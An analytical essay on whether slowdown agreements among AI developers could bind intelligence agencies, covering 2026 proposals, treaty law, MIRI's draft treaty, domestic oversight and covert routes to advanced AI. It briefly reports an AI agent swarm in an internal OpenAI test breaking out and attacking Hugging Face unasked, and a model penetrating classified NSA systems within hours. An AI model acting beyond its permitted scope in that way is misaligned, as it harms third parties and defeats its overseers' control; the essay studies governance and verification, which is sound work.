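# Whether a slowdown agreement among AI developers can bind government intelligence agencies

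## The slowdown proposals and the doubt about secret state programmes

A slowdown agreement is a commitment by several AI developers, or by their governments, to limit or pause development of the most capable AI systems. Campaigners have proposed such agreements since 2023. The idea became a central political issue in 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that development had to slow.

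The slowdown proposals concern frontier developers, meaning the companies and other bodies that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The public knows who most of these developers are and roughly what they are building, but intelligence agencies work in secret. They have large budgets, legal authority to keep secrets from most of their own government, and a professional interest in any technology that helps them break into computers or make sense of intercepted messages. If the companies slow down while an agency somewhere carries on, the agreement may restrain the wrong people. How serious that worry is depends partly on law and history, and partly on what it takes to build such a system.

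### How a frontier system is trained and run

Today's frontier AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In later stages, the network attempts tasks such as writing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the system, which is why the theft of weights comes up in discussions of AI and spies.

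Training and running both consume compute, the processing work that engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The word "compute" also covers the chips that supply the work. Since chips differ in speed, analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model announced in 2022, that would have the same processing power. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 of them busy at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

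100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, so 50,000 of the faster chips would do the same job in the same time as 100,000 H100s. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a large model.

The world's stock of these chips is growing fast and unevenly spread. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022 and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs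 a brake pedal* (2026).

An AI developer needs skilled people as well as chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI systems now do a good part of both. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, while the model of April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast on average. People were still better at choosing which goals were worth pursuing. The trend affects secrecy as well as speed, because a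 project that needs fewer engineers has fewer people who might reveal it.

### What intelligence agencies do

Intelligence agencies collect secrets by intercepting communications, breaking into computers and recruiting people inside foreign organisations. Some also run covert operations, which are actions abroad in which a government hides its role, and some protect their own government's codes and networks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign signals and secures the government's classified systems. The Central Intelligence Agency handles human sources and runs covert operations. China's Ministry of State Security combines espionage abroad with counter-intelligence at home.

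Advanced AI is useful for much of this. In the first weeks of one Anthropic project, the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and attackers can use unpatched vulnerabilities to break into computers. Goldstein mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations.

An agency that uses a company's model is a customer, and what it can get depends on what the company has built. A secret state programme, by contrast, would be work on advanced AI that a government runs or pays for and hides from the other parties to an agreement, and sometimes from most of its own officials.

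### The events of 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June, is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic warned that this point could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though it did not think the point had arrived or was inevitable. It also warned that small faults in today's models might compound as models build further models. The company therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected to slow down if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

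The conditions were demanding. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic conceded that even detection, a lower standard than verification, would be harder than in earlier arms control: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company worried that "a bad actor" might use a slowdown to jump ahead in secret, but did not say whether it meant a rival firm or a government.

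On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, arguing that no company or country would slow down alone. They did not call for a pause. Some signed with misgivings. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI said in a company response, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that the world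 would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

By then, people usually described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every developer might prefer that all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that turned the general wish into a plan. He gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And during an internal OpenAI test, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months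 a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet. By pacing he did not mean a halt to training. He meant a rate of progress that leaves time to make each model safe and lets outsiders confirm it, and he proposed to get there in three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, in training as well as in finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
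2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rival firms may agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

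Under the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Common testing of models before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pacing or pause the hardest. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, arguing that each side would keep its deterrent and lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast.

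He also saw a limit to how far the democracies could slow down on their own. In a passage Berkowitz quotes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party that had not slowed would pull ahead. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling.

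Rivals voiced support within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of labs from one country would be writing the rules for everyone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

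President Trump refused the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that there could be guardrails but named none, and on 14 September he called the companies' fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, told the companies to slow down if they thought they should and to stop pretending they needed permission.

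An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* gives the main passages. Two days after the editorial, the same newspaper ran a report by Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts argued that the American advocates and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. The export controls in Amodei's plan lent this reading some support, and a government that suspects an agreement is a trap has less reason to keep it.

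Outside evaluators nevertheless began work inside Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encouraged similar arrangements at other companies. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei reviewed this progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. At the start of December, an enforceable limit on the pace of development remained a proposal.

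### The sceptical argument

All of these measures deal with companies, or with governments in their public dealings. The doubt about intelligence agencies starts there. People tend to voice it in fragments, as a remark about spies or about what China would do in secret. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Intelligence agencies are not parties to a slowdown agreement.
2. They can obtain advanced AI without the help of the labs that have paused.
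3. Their governments have reason to cheat.
4. The other parties would not see the cheating.
5. Cheating that nobody sees would give the cheater a decisive advantage.

The sceptic concludes that a pause by the labs restrains only developers who work openly. The rest of this section explains why each of these premises has some initial appeal, and later sections test them.

The 2026 slowdown proposals appear to centre on companies. Companies made the pledges, their employees signed the letter, and Amodei's evaluators would work in company offices. The doubt about secret state programmes arises because model weights are a file that a thief can copy, and a government can buy or seize chips and hire the people who know how to use the technology.

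Anthropic supplied the reasoning behind the third premise when it said that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins shows that a head of government sees the stakes the same way. The fourth premise rests on the comparison with missile silos. A data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers.

The fifth depends most on recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, a lead of a few months could widen by itself, so a secret programme would not need to stay hidden for long. A secret programme also undermines Amodei's limit on how far the democracies can slow down. Suppose American companies lead the visible Chinese developers by nine months, while a hidden Chinese programme is four months ahead of those developers. The real American lead is then five months, and nobody in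 Washington knows it. Chinese officials have to make the same calculation about the NSA.

The first four premises, if true, support the conclusion that a pause would leave secret programmes unrestrained. The fifth is needed to make that a reason to refuse a pause, since an agreement that a few small programmes evade may still be worth having if they gain little by evading it. Most of the premises are matters of degree. An agency might be able to hide a thousand chips but not a million, or a million for three months but not for three years, so the strength of the argument depends on how extensive and prolonged the cheating could plausibly be.

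## What it would mean for an agency to be bound

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that intelligence agencies are not parties to a slowdown agreement. This is true of every proposal so far, and it would also be true of a treaty, because states, not their agencies, sign treaties. Whether it matters depends on what "bound" means. People use the word for at least four conditions, and an agency can meet one without meeting the others.

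### Four senses of the word

An agency has a legal duty when a statute or treaty forbids it to do something, whether or not anybody enforces the rule. In October 1984 the US Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other body "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money on the Contras, the rebels then fighting Nicaragua's government. President Reagan wanted the rebels to survive, and members of his National Security Council staff kept them supplied with money from foreign donors and secret arms sales to Iran. Some CIA officers helped, although the law covered them. The White House was encouraging the work, money was available, and nobody caught them for two years.

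An agency is under orders when its own government has told it not to do something. For example, the framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25) barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The rule rested on the president's authority alone, so a later president could revoke it.

A lack of computing power can keep an agency from training a large model even if no rule forbids it. For example, a small country's security service that has signed nothing and owns 100 H100-equivalents would need about 274 years to complete the training run in the earlier example, which takes 100 days on 100,000 H100s.

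Deterrence works on an agency that is free and able to act but expects others to find out and punish it. In South Africa's nuclear programme, deterrence reached only the part that others could watch. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing an underground test site in the Kalahari desert, and American satellite pictures confirmed it. South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the test-ban treaty it had joined permitted underground explosions. It abandoned the test after the United States, the Soviet Union and several European governments applied pressure, but it kept building bombs in secret and had finished six before it gave them up.

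People on both sides argue badly when they confuse these conditions. A lawyer might prove that a treaty covers the NSA without showing whether the NSA would comply, and a sceptic might point out that no spy agency signed the open letter of July 2026 without showing which agencies have the chips to proceed on their own.

### Pledges among companies

A contract or pledge creates duties for those who make it. If the leading American developers agreed to train nothing larger than today's models, each could hold the others to it, but none would have a claim against the NSA, which could carry on with whatever models it already had.

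The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, is such a pledge, also signed by President Trump, on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives most of the wording. Each company is to monitor its models "during training and deployment" for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

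On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for this. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company should have its internal team and its auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls and a first compliance review by the board committee are due by 31 January 2027.

The document carries no legal weight, Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, although Trump told journalists that it was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The law firm Crowell & Moring,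 in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), calls it a light approach and quotes the president's term for it, "self-policing".

The Accord does little to restrain intelligence agencies. The companies made its commitments, and although Trump said he had signed "as president", he promised nothing about what his own agencies would build or use. The four layers also set no limit on speed, so a company could satisfy all of them and train as fast as it liked. The Accord's best hold on agencies is the phrase "training and deployment", which has no exception for classified networks, so an auditor might reasonably ask how a company's model behaves when an agency uses it. But the Accord doesn't guarantee the security clearance or the agency cooperation that the auditor would need to get an answer.

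A compulsory scheme aimed at companies could leave much the same gap. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists rules that Washington could impose on American developers. One would make each company devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

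But an intelligence agency is an outside customer. Compute sold to the NSA would count towards the company's 70 per cent, and the agency could use it for its own AI research unless some other rule prevented that. The group considered that companies might use outside customers as a loophole, and would have them agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone else. That would stop the results from flowing back to the developer, but it wouldn't limit what a government customer keeps for itself.

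### Orders from the president

A president can bind the agencies directly by executive order or national security memorandum, without a vote in Congress, but a later order or memorandum can undo an earlier one. NSM-25 lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. He replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the CIA and FBI, among others.

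The orders now in force push agencies towards more AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, agencies are to speed up adoption, bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and build high-security computing facilities that can run future systems at scale. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first, including tasks with deadlines for the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or to conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). These limits apply only to how agencies use AI, so an agency could respect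 all of them while training the most capable model in the world.

Parts of the memorandum would also hinder a slowdown that companies organised among themselves. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system on which American warfighters depend. A developer that wanted to withdraw a model for safety reasons might therefore have to leave it running on military networks until officials agreed. Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). It is unclear how officials would apply this requirement to a company that slowed down against the president's wishes.

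A president who favoured a slowdown could issue an order reversing all this. Foreign governments would still have little reason to rely on the new order, because a president can depart from an order without announcing it. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the reasoning of a secret Justice Department opinion: "Rather than violate an executive order, the President has instead modified or waived it." On that view, a president could leave a public order to stop training in place while a secret one permitted the work. Secret directives are fairly common. In 2018 Trump signed one that loosened the rules for offensive cyber operations, and members of Congress pressed the White House for more than a year before they could read it.

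### Statutes and their exemptions

A statute is more durable because a legislature has to debate its repeal more or less in public. But AI laws tend to exclude intelligence agencies.

Under Article 2(3), the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers an agency's contractors as well as the agency itself. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to a spy service must still follow the Act in its civilian business. But while a company that puts a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the European market must notify the European Commission, an agency that trained an identical model for its own analysts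 would not have to notify anyone.

The EU's founding treaties limited what the AI Act could cover, because they leave national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Under Article 2(3), the Act therefore does not affect national powers in that field.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law and with respect for its democratic institutions. Unlike the EU exemption, this one is optional, so a government could choose to bring its agencies in. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence altogether. The condition about international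 law places some limits on surveillance, on which human rights courts have ruled many times, but none on the size of a training run, which no rule of international law restricts.

These clauses show what governments accept when they regulate products and protect individual rights, but they don't prove that governments will always exempt their agencies. Arms control has a different tradition. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons, with no exemption for intelligence services. Whether a slowdown agreement exempted those services would depend largely on whether its drafters came from arms control or from product regulation and rights law.

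Even a ban aimed at government work may contain an exception that outsiders cannot read. In 2003 the US Congress cut off money for Terrorism Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search vast stores of personal data for signs of terrorist plots. The same provision allowed work on certain tools for foreign intelligence to continue, as described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the NSA and acquired new names. Congress had knowingly let some of the research it publicly ended continue in secret, and a foreign government would suspect it of doing the same with AI.

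Congress controls agency funding, so it could pass a stricter law that forbids every agency to spend anything on training above a stated threshold, with no annex. That law would create a legal duty and, if budget officials enforced it, would also make agencies less able to do such training.

### Treaties and the responsibility of states

A treaty binds the whole state, and under international law the state is responsible for what its intelligence service does. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of "any State organ" is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or position. Article 7 applies this even when the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", and Article 8 extends it to private persons who act on a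 state's instructions or under its direction or control. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 4 as customary law in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide.

The sceptic's first premise therefore loses most of its legal force if the agreement is a treaty between states, because the CIA would not need to sign it, just as the US Army does not need to sign the Geneva Conventions.

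A government also cannot use its own secrecy laws to excuse breaking a treaty, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking "the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform one. If the United States had promised in a treaty to open certain data centres, it could not cite its classification rules as a reason to keep them closed. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary international law.

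A treaty that binds a state under international law may not be enforceable in that state's own courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that some treaties create no rule that American courts will enforce until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The statute on covert action forbids a president to authorise anything that would violate "the Constitution or any statute of the United States", a prohibition that does not mention treaties. An American official might therefore take part in a breach of international law without breaking any law that a domestic court would apply, so a statute implementing the treaty would matter nearly as much as the treaty itself. Under such a statute, the agency's lawyers would have to treat a forbidden training run as a crime or an unlawful use of funds.

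State responsibility also can be invoked in practice only after somebody has found the programme and shown whose it is. An injured state may then demand that the violator stop and make amends, take proportionate countermeasures and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend the treaty. Deterrence therefore has to come from something other than the legal duty the treaty creates.

### How MIRI's draft treats governments' own projects

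The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has tried to write a treaty with both. It has warned for many years that AI far more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft and a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, which goes well beyond a slowdown. It is useful here because MIRI took secret state programmes seriously and named covert projects inside member countries among the reasons the agreement might fail.

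The draft has no national security exemption. Under Article IV, each party agrees "to not conduct" training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, not to permit them by anyone in its jurisdiction. Article VIII does the same for prohibited research. The first half of each promise covers the state's own work, and the second covers the work of companies. The hardware rule also applies regardless of who owns the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, which is one the owner has reported and opened to agreed monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

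Some less conspicuous clauses would also constrain an agency. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an agency could not excuse a large secret model by saying it was for translating intercepts. A party that discovers a forbidden run must halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body, and on a plain reading this applies even when the run belongs to the government's own intelligence agency.

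For military and intelligence data centres, Article VII(5) permits lighter checks, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This is a form of managed access, in which inspectors check an agreed point while the host shields unrelated secrets. Scher and colleagues expect agencies to resist any monitoring of computers that have nothing to do with AI, but still insist on verifying that nobody uses those computers for dangerous AI work. They concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if parties thought it unfair. The obvious place for a government to hide a project would also be a site that already qualified for the lighter checks.

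The weakest point in the legal design is the rule for challenge inspections, in which one party requests an inspection of a suspected site in another country. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and a country may face up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, and the draft does not bar the accused country from voting. The United States could therefore veto an inspection of an NSA site, and China could veto one at its Ministry of State Security. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

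If one side used its veto, the other could still investigate and respond. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body collected, and a refusal would itself be suspicious. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. After that, the draft allows cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware, against both members and non-members. The draft requires no prior vote of the Council, which reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression.

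Article XII gives the draft most of its force against a secret state programme, through deterrence. Its legal basis is doubtful. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The practical doubt is larger, because bombing an intelligence site in China or the United States would risk a nuclear war, unlike bombing a data centre in a small non-member state. An agency in either country could reasonably discount the threat of bombing, though perhaps not the threat of sabotage.

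The draft would also protect public officials and contractors who act as whistleblowers. They could speak despite confidentiality agreements, and member states would have to offer them asylum. Under current American law, an official who gave a foreign body classified details of an NSA project would commit a serious crime. Congress would have to change that law before the United States could join in good faith, and a government's willingness to make such a change would be a fair test of whether it meant to comply.

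A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them inoperable, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Provisions like these can fail, according to the commentary. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

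### Disobedience and domestic oversight

Orders and treaties rely on agencies doing what their governments tell them, but agencies do not always obey. The CIA, for example, kept a stock of toxins after President Nixon ordered their destruction.

A cluster fit for frontier training would be much harder to hide than a few grams of poison in a laboratory freezer. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 of them would cost around $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main civilian-run intelligence budget, in fiscal year 2024. An agency that defied the president by building such a cluster would have to hide spending equal to about 4 per cent of that budget from the officials who prepare it and the committees that approve it. Defiance on that scale seems very unlikely.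 An agency might more plausibly disobey at the margins, by reading the word "training" narrowly or keeping a copy of a model that it should have deleted.

An agency that disobeys an order to stop is less of a danger than a government that secretly orders its agency to continue. Whether anyone outside the executive branch would know about such an order depends on domestic oversight, which is more extensive in the United States than in most countries. US law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees also authorise the agencies' funding through classified schedules, and their staff can ask questions about a new data centre.

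In extraordinary circumstances, a president may limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders. For some highly secret Pentagon programmes, the defence secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each relevant committee. These legislators have few colleagues to consult and usually cannot bring staff or take notes away, so they would struggle to judge whether a computing project is a code-breaking machine or an AI training cluster.

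People who do know what an agency is doing cannot disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would anger Americans if they learned of it, but he could not tell them what it was. They found out in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of people. Congressional committees had received briefings on the programme, and a secret court had approved it. Oversight had worked in the sense that other branches of government knew about the programme, but a foreign state would have learned nothing from that oversight.

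Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, see more detail than legislators do. But the CIA's director may stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department.

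Ordinary courts see the least of what intelligence agencies do. A judge learns of a programme only if somebody brings a case, and people who cannot prove that a secret programme harmed them usually lack standing to sue. If a case does go ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953, to keep the evidence out. The secret court that approves surveillance for foreign intelligence has no general authority over which models an agency trains.

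These bodies could still help a slowdown agreement. If Congress had made the limits part of American law, an inspector general could report a breach as a violation of that law, and committee members who had voted for the limits would have a reason to object. Without such a law, the same people might learn of a secret training programme and approve of it. They would have no duty to explain the programme to Beijing in either case.

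China has almost none of these checks. The Ministry of State Security answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and Xi Jinping heads both the party's national security commission and the commission that commands the armed forces. The National People's Congress has no counterpart to the American intelligence committees, and Chinese courts work under party direction. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and leaves the agencies largely to supervise themselves. The party can punish intelligence officials severely. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence for corruption in 2018. But the party controls daily operations less closely than the formal hierarchy suggests, because local security bureaus hire private hacking firms, as documents leaked from the contractor i-Soon showed in 2024. An order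 from Xi to stop might well bind Chinese agencies more tightly than a presidential memorandum binds the NSA, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out whether he had given it.

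## How an intelligence agency could obtain advanced AI during a pause

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that agencies can get advanced AI without help from the labs that have paused. An agency could keep using existing models, commission secret work from a company that has publicly stopped, train its own model, or steal one. Using or stealing an existing model gives an agency today's frontier at best. Getting past that frontier requires more training, which a slowdown agreement would limit. The premise is therefore easy to defend if it means that agencies would have powerful AI during a pause, but much harder if it means that they could keep improving that AI as fast as the labs did before it.

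### Models that agencies already use

To run an existing model, an agency needs only a copy of the weights and enough chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the weights and 16 would leave some memory for running the model. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep a cluster of 16 H100s outside a declared facility. An agency would want far more chips to serve thousands of analysts, but still many fewer than it would need for training.

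Whether a lab's pause would interrupt this use depends on who controls the machines. A pause at Anthropic would leave the Pentagon's copy of Claude running. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that Claude runs there on an air-gapped system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. According to the account of his testimony in *When the court said Orwellian*, Anthropic has no remote access or kill switch and cannot push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version, after deployment.

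The NSA seems to have been more exposed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Mondaq's *License To Model* adds that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Defense One (2026) then reported that the change could disrupt some of the NSA's work with Mythos. The most likely explanation is that the agency got at least part of its access through systems that Anthropic controlled. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5.

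The NSA has good reason to want its own copies of advanced AI models. Defense One reported that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, said Mythos had gotten into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. The deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). British intelligence has said it can use Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

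An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gives the NSA an early look at new models. In it, Trump told the agency's director and other officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days before release. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Nobody has said publicly whether the agency keeps copies, but if it does, it may already have stronger AI than anyone can buy.

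Outsiders would see very little of an agency's use of its existing models, because an analyst's queries on a classified network leave no trace outside it. Most slowdown proposals would permit this use, but it still matters to a slowdown because models now do a good part of the work of AI research. An agency with spare chips could use the models it already has to design a better one.

### Commissioning work from a company that has paused

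A government can hide a large project behind a cover story if a contractor is willing to help. In the early 1970s the CIA paid for a ship to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, and the businessman Howard Hughes lent his name to the claim that the ship would mine the seabed. The story held until after the CIA attempted the lift in the summer of 1974. Similarly, a developer that had announced a pause could say that its clusters were serving customers while a small team with security clearances trained a model for the NSA.

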